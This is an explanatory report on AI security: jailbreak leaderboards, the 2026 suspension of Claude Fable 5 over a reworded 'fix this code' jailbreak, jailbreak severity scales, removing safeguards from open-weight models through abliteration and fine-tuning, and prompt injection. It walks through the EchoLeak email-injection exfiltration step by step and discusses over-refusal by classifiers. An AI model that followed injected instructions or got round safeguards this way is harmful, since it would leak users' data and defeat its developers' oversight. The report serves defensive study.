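FAR.AI also tested three older models. It found no universal jailbreaks in two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or in Fable 5 and Sol, so its test can't show whether the newer models are an improvement on those two.

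The expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall for Grok 4.5. xAI seems to have repaired the biological safeguards but not the others.

Anthropic's models have changed in both directions as well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) updates the red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and adds the newer Fable 5.1. Franco heads the security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, which develops the attack software used in the study and has no connection with Anthropic. The 7,826 harmful requests fall into ten categories, including cybersecurity, child safety and copyright.

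All three models faced two of the attacks. In *tree search*, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and refines them over up to three rounds. In *persuasion*, it rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without seeing any reply. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

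| Attack | Attempts per model | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 7,826 | 667 (8.5%) | 393 (5.0%) | 685 (8.8%) |
| Persuasion | 7,826 | 235 (3.0%) | 33 (0.4%) | 597 (7.6%) |
| Both | 15,652 | 902 (5.8%) | 426 (2.7%) | 1,282 (8.2%) |

Fable 5 was more robust overall than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 was less robust than either, but the results varied by category. The success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. The two attacks together succeeded on 45.6% of attempts to get Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation. On cybersecurity, both Fable models were far more robust than Opus 4.8, with attack success rates of 0.3% and 1.2% compared with 9.2%.

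Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not answering. Across the two attacks, it returned nothing to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and somewhat more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). With persuasion, the models differed just as much when only answered attempts were counted. Not answering still stops an attack, but a company may give up this protection when honest users complain about refusals.

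Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which is a serious flaw in the comparison. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with both persuasion and tree search, whereas most of the change was in persuasion. But a stronger attacker might help more with persuasion, which depends on a single well-written message, while tree search gives a weaker writer several tries. Fable 5.1 may well be easier to persuade, but nobody will know by how much until someone runs the new attacker against Fable 5.

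These results are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco counts every request for which the attacker found some wording that worked, and many of the requests are about subjects that Anthropic guards less closely than weapons. FAR.AI looked for one reusable technique that would work on most requests in a domain.

Rankings by security vendors also change quickly. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) added Grok 4.5 to the index in last place. By November, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* listed the later Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.3, slightly ahead of Fable 5.1. xAI may have improved its safeguards a lot in three months. However, F5 Labs (2026) had ranked Grok 4.3 last among the latest flagship models in July, and its score then jumped from 16 that month to 70 in August. One model's score shouldn't change that much, so the index is weak evidence of a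 trend.

FAR.AI plans to add new models to its leaderboard as they come out, which would help keep it current. In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only the four models from July. All four companies had released newer models by the end of the year.

### Switching to the weakest model

FAR.AI concludes from the gap between companies that security depends on the weakest model available to attackers, because they can switch to another model when one refuses. If this is right, even excellent safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't make AI as a whole secure.

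The argument works well for tasks that all the models can do. If we take FAR.AI's headline prices at face value, a criminal who wants help with something any of the four could manage would pay $58 to break Grok. He would still pay $58 if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, but $278 if xAI made Grok as hard to break as Gemini. FAR.AI tested only models that companies keep on their own servers, and an equally capable open-weight model could lower the price further.

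But if only Fable 5 can do the task, a jailbroken Grok can't replace it, and Fable 5's safeguards are the only protection. How often this happens depends on how much the models differ in ability. In July 2026, F5 Labs found that the latest flagship models were fairly close in general performance, with averages between about 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 16 to 93. That supports FAR.AI's argument, but averages can hide large differences in the most dangerous work. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, for example, Sol did far better than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5.

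Switching has other drawbacks for an attacker. Someone who tries several services has more chances to get caught, as FAR.AI points out, and may settle for a less ambitious crime. The answers may also be worse. FAR.AI checked that they were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses a version of the weakest-model argument in its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing models or tools allow. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it also means that the worse one company's safeguards are, the less serious a similar jailbreak looks on other companies' models.

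### What the Minimal Standard asks of developers

FAR.AI's proposed remedy is a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It asks developers to make sure that no known or easily found combination of the 67 parts reliably gets a model to help with attacks in the five domains. Developers can choose how to do this, but FAR.AI recommends several methods:

- monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer even when the answer itself is in code
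- monitor its internal activations, as Anthropic and OpenAI do
- filter questions and answers separately, taking account of earlier messages and common encodings
- train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's
- test combinations of jailbreaks, since a model that resists each trick by itself may fail when an attacker combines them

Passing the standard wouldn't certify a model as secure, but failing would mean people can break it with methods that competitors already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services.

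"Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", according to FAR.AI's launch post. This seems right for the attacks in the standard, because two companies have already stopped them. But those companies needed more than a year of repeated testing and repair, so a competitor that starts now may not catch up quickly. The position is notable because FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, his interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

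The standard's one large gap is that it sets no limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse, so a chatbot that refused every question about chemistry would pass the chemical part. A company under pressure to pass could easily make its filters too broad, as Anthropic did at first with Fable 5's biology filter. Testing models on harmless questions too would show which developers had met the standard without making their models much less useful.

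## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The government and Anthropic both accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. A month later, the model withstood every attack in the tests that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes.

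### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had by then spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its cloud customers, then got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system.

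Amazon took its concerns to senior officials that Thursday, according to a Politico story cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had not heard of any national security threat beforehand. Both accounts could be true if the 90 minutes came at the end of the talks.

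At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. This order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less guarded sibling Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

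The order was poorly suited to dealing with a faulty safeguard. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring Anthropic's British and Canadian researchers. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation called it "not well thought-out" in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

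Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, describes the episode as the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

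### The government's case

Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. The government's reasons are therefore known mainly from officials' remarks and press reports.

CyberScoop reported that the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused.

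Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. This would be the best reason for urgency, but nobody has made the evidence public. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, and that the company blocks users in China. People can disguise their location online, so the block doesn't disprove the suspicion.

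Officials had reason to worry because Anthropic itself had warned earlier in the year that Mythos could cause serious damage in the wrong hands, and Fable 5 offered the public the same class of model behind safeguards. An official who believed that warning could reasonably see a bypass in the first week as a sign that the safeguards were weak, even if this bypass had produced nothing dangerous.

How strong a sign it was depends on how often strong safeguards would have the same problem. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the safeguards are weak after someone finds a bypass:

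new odds = old odds × P(bypass | weak) / P(bypass | strong)

Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, somebody would have found one whether the safeguards were weak or strong, so the discovery is hardly any evidence that they are weak. But Amazon's bypass was very simple, which is more worrying. Suppose weak safeguards are twice as likely as strong ones to have such a simple gap. An official who had put the chance of weak safeguards at 10% should then raise it to about 18%. This may be enough to justify urgent testing, but whether it justifies a suspension depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and how much harm the suspension would do.

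### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon has not released its paper. A spokesperson said governments often consult the company about security risks, but Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The technical details come mostly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She says she is the only outside expert to have read the paper, Techzine reports.

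According to her account in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026), the researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. The code was open-source software with publicly known flaws and others that the researchers had planted.

Moussouris argues that this wasn't a jailbreak, because fixing flawed code is ordinary defensive work. She blamed the order on a shortage of expert advice about "how defense looks a lot like offense in cybersecurity". A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a good repair also shows an attacker where the flaw was. Still, Fable 5 refused a request and then carried it out once it was reworded. It seems fair to call that a jailbreak, though possibly a harmless one.

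Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic did not mention the exploit code and described the findings as a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It later listed exploit development among the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By the company's rules, the bypass went slightly further than routine defensive work, even if the code was of no new use to an attacker.

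These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is. The researchers apparently tried it on flaws that were easy to find, and such flaws can't show whether it unlocks abilities that weaker models lack. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and check whether asking Fable 5 to "fix" the code reveals them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but neither of its two accounts of the episode describes a test like this.

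Many outside experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their main arguments, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), were that other leading models had the same issue and that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. But if Moussouris was the only outsider who had read Amazon's paper, the other signatories were relying on second-hand accounts. Stamos didn't blame Amazon for running the test. He told Tech Policy Press that a company hosting Anthropic's models shares responsibility for their security.

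Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models.

### The safety margin

Requests about cybersecurity range from clearly harmless, such as asking for help setting up a firewall, to clearly harmful, such as asking for ransomware. Many fall in between. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are meant to block the harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as some that are probably harmless, which fall in what Anthropic calls the *safety margin*.

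As a simplified example, suppose that a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100. Requests become dangerous at 60, but the classifier blocks everything above 40, so the safety margin is 20 points wide. A jailbreak that makes any request look 15 points safer will get a request that scores 50 past the classifier, because it now appears to score 35. A request that scores 60 will appear to score 45, and the classifier will still block it. If danger starts at h and blocking starts at t, a jailbreak that lowers every score by d points reaches dangerous requests only when

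d > h − t

Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June minor, because they unlocked only requests within the margin or, at most, ambiguous ones, and nothing clearly dangerous. More serious jailbreaks unlock one specific harmful ability. A universal jailbreak in effect makes every request score zero, so no margin can stop it.

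As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its release, and 0DIN counted 11 jailbreaks that worked on it, but neither shows that any of these jailbreaks was universal. A social media claim of a universal jailbreak is a reason to investigate, but proving it would require showing that a single technique works across many harmful tasks, and ideally having an independent tester repeat it.

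The example above also assumes that a request has a fixed level of danger. But in cybersecurity, as Anthropic acknowledges, the danger often depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. A classifier usually can't determine either, so a wide margin blocks many honest users.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't cover other techniques.

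Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists considered the old safeguards strong even though those safeguards had prompted the order, but they may have reached that view only after the order was issued.

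When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. The user may therefore get much the same answer as before, unless Opus 4.8 refuses. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the original answers were harmless. The classifier would do more for security if the jailbreak could also have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

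The downside was more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many, but even an accurate classifier can produce many when attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, and that a classifier catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 10,000 honest requests, or roughly 100 for every malicious one it catches.

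Users had complained about broad blocking before the suspension. Days after Fable 5 came back, some reported that it restricted more coding tasks than before. Anthropic promised that over the following weeks it would get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

### Scoring the jailbreak

Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible and expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. In June, it argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is hard to dispute, since UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested for its 2025 report.

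Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It proposes judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. This is a better standard than whether a jailbreak exists, but it requires a measurement that officials trust. In June 2026, AI companies and the government had no agreed way to make that measurement.

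Anthropic published a draft scale soon afterwards, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get the level. Amazon's technique would score roughly as follows:

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
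| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0, if Anthropic's comparisons are right |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | Probably above 0, since it found several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and prompting skill does an attack take? | Probably high, since the prompt was a plain request |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | High, since the wording was simple and soon became public |

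Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so the technique is CJS-0 whatever its total, however easy it is to find and use. But if the same wording got Fable 5 to reveal serious flaws that no other model could find, the capability gain would be high, and so would most of the other scores. The rating could then rise from the bottom of the scale to near the top, so it matters a lot whether anyone has tried the technique on difficult flaws.

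Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one, such as when a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. The level can still change over time as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

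### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers cyber jailbreaks and uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar", though it couldn't confirm that Anthropic contributed to the Forum's version.

One difference is that the Forum scores severity and likelihood separately. Severity combines capability gain with the range of tasks the jailbreak unlocks, and likelihood combines how easy the jailbreak is to use with how easy it is to find. The two scores add up to a rating from low to critical, although capability gain limits how much the other factors can change it.

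The top scores for capability gain also mean different things. Anthropic scores how useful the model is to a skilled attacker, and gives its highest score to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The Forum scores how much of the model's ability the safeguards still hold back, so a jailbreak gets the highest score when it leaves the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards.

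Amazon's technique would probably get the lowest rating from the Forum too, because it would again score zero for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security procedures.

A shared scale would have made the June dispute more precise, but the two sides could still have disagreed about the capability gain. It also matters who does the scoring. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the companies whose products would be rated are also writing the rules. Drawing on experience as an outside tester, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and alone set the timetable for repairs.

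The government may now be better able to check a company's claims. Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what leading models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Anthropic has also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. With both the process and the access, officials could run the missing test on difficult flaws themselves before deciding whether to suspend a model, though outsiders couldn't check a classified result.

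The Forum was accepting comments on its framework until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

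## Open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed

In June 2026 Anthropic was able to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone and then bring it back with a new classifier. It couldn't have done either if it had published the model's weights (its parameters), because a developer can't delete or repair the copies that other people have downloaded.

Open-weight models are a problem for the claim that research will keep making AI safer. Developers can build better safeguards into future models, but the ones they have already released will stay as they are. Releasing a safer version doesn't help much either, because a malicious user can keep the old one.

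A model can become more dangerous after its release. In two weeks, UK AISI raised a leading model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, changing only its instructions and tools. But software companies keep fixing flaws, so an old model will find fewer weaknesses in up-to-date systems.

### What remains when a user runs the model alone

On a commercial service, most safeguards are outside the model. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers, and no company can see their conversations or ban their account.

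Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the standing instructions that tell it how to behave. The security firm Mindgard jailbroke one such model, Kimi 2.6, by tampering with those instructions, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Mindgard reported the problem to Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, but had not heard back. Even a quick fix would have reached only users who chose to install it.

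The remaining safeguard, refusal training, changes the parameters themselves, but it mostly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such changes as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Further training can remove the wrapper with relatively few examples, because the model doesn't have to relearn the subject. This can also happen by accident, for example when a company retrains a model on its own documents.

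Another method, called *abliteration*, finds and cancels the pattern a model uses to recognise harmful requests. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Open and closed models got similar scores, but every abliterated model failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after abliteration.

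Few people need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. In autumn 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The test measured whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

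### Fifteen times easier to compromise

According to the summary published with Davies's 2025 talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This matches the ratio in UK AISI's trends report, where the institute's experts needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one.

The figure seems to come from a single pair of times, and the closed model was one of the better-defended ones. Another company's closed model took about 30 minutes, only one and a half times as long as the open one. For someone starting from scratch, a closed model with weak safeguards may be nearly as easy to break as an open one.

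In other ways the figure understates the difference. Someone who downloads an abliterated copy doesn't even need 20 minutes. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded model will keep working, whereas a company can block one on its own service as soon as it discovers it.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Chinese companies develop many of the strongest open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable of them when it came out in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits without any stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones.

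CAISI left the model's refusal training in place for all these tests. It describes the results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because a user who hosts the model can remove the refusals.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published the next major test, a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, on 23 July, when the model was available only through Moonshot's own service. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

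Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. The model succeeded in only one of ten attempts, but nobody can ban a user who runs his own copy, so he can keep trying. If the true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time. But on a real, defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

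On another test, K3 was much further behind. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target. The best American models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

Tests like these are most useful before the developer releases the weights, while it can still change the model or withhold it. But in August 2026 the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models reportedly didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

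### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have tried to train models to resist tampering. Circuit Breakers scrambles a model's internal activations when the model processes harmful material, but it was one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke with jailbreaks. A related method also disturbs the activations during training to draw out hidden abilities, which the training can then suppress.

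These methods have not held up well. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training consistently undoes existing techniques within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. In their own tests, Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. Researchers tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program searched the text for terms related to biological threats and flagged about 8% of the documents. One version of the filter removed everything flagged. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

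The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about biology with possible military uses when they couldn't compare possible answers. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods could withstand.

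That is a big improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which might cost around a hundred dollars to rent. The 300 million tokens were about 0.06% of the models' original training data. A well-funded group could train for much longer if it could find enough suitable text.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the abstract with the question, the filtered models did well. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model may not add much. It might add more if a project required combining many papers that the person couldn't understand.

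Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it worse at using the supplied text. No combination of defences, however, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information. The team also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats, but this often raised the models' scores on the test.

It is unclear how well filtering would work on larger models, or for hacking, where dangerous knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Several UK AISI staff worked on the study, which the institute calls early evidence, and it is unsure how precise and effective filtering can be in practice.

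### How long closed models keep a capability scarce

Removable safeguards would matter less if open-weight models were always far behind the best closed models. Several groups have estimated the lag by finding how long ago the best closed models reached the level that open models have just reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an index that combines many tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tasks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an estimate from CAISI, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) also gives one.

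| Source | Published in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | May | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's estimate has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025, slightly less than Epoch's later figure. The true lag may be longer than some of these estimates, since *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two.

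The lag limits what even perfect safeguards on a closed model can achieve. Suppose that attackers need a time J to find a lasting jailbreak for a new closed model, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears after a time L. The new ability then stays out of their reach for roughly

min(J, L)

that is, whichever time is shorter. If L is six months, raising J from one month to six gains defenders five months, but raising it from six months to five years gains them nothing more. Research on safeguards for closed models can therefore lengthen the "adaptation buffer" only up to the lag. After that, security depends on what defenders did in the meantime.

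The formula assumes that open models catch up on every ability at the same rate. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Many people also can't run the best open models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index used in that comparison. A hobbyist with one graphics card therefore has to wait longer for the same capabilities than a criminal group that can rent data-centre hardware.

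### The case for openness

Some benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to an AI company, and the developer can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Outside researchers can also examine and modify the parameters, which some safety research requires. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study what filtering does.

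Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but their safeguards mistook the work for an attempted attack, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws.

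Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that openness seems at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, CBS News reports. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Developers could instead give defenders access to a less guarded closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but that helps only the defenders they have approved.

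Releasing a model's weights is easiest to defend when the model can't do much harm even without safeguards. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards.

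An open-weight model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the best closed models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

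## Prompt injection and other failures of AI agents

Prompt injection happens when an AI system obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. It matters most for *agents*, AI systems that can take actions such as sending messages, running software or buying things. Even if a company trusts every employee who uses its agent, an outsider can try to take control of the agent by hiding instructions in an email to one of them.

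### One stream of text

Ordinary software can keep instructions apart from data. For example, a programmer building a shop's website can write the database command for looking up a customer in advance, leaving a slot for the name. The database never runs what the customer types there as a command. Many early websites had no such slots, so attackers could steal or alter whole databases by typing commands into web forms. This attack, called SQL injection, is now rare.

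David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no separate slot for data. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to obey the applicant but can't rule it out, because the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence.

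The damage depends on what the agent can do. A hijacked chatbot with no tools can give a bad answer, while one with tools may also be able to open files and send email. David C advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the firm Aim Security found that they could extract a company's private data by sending it a single email. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software, which can read an employee's messages and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

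1. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, phrased as an ordinary request to a colleague. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot fetched the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in it.
3. Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed most outside links from answers, but missed one way of writing them.
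4. The employee's app tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch addresses elsewhere on request. That request carried the confidential details to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot also had instructions not to mention the email, so the only visible sign might have been a broken image. Anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf was exposed.

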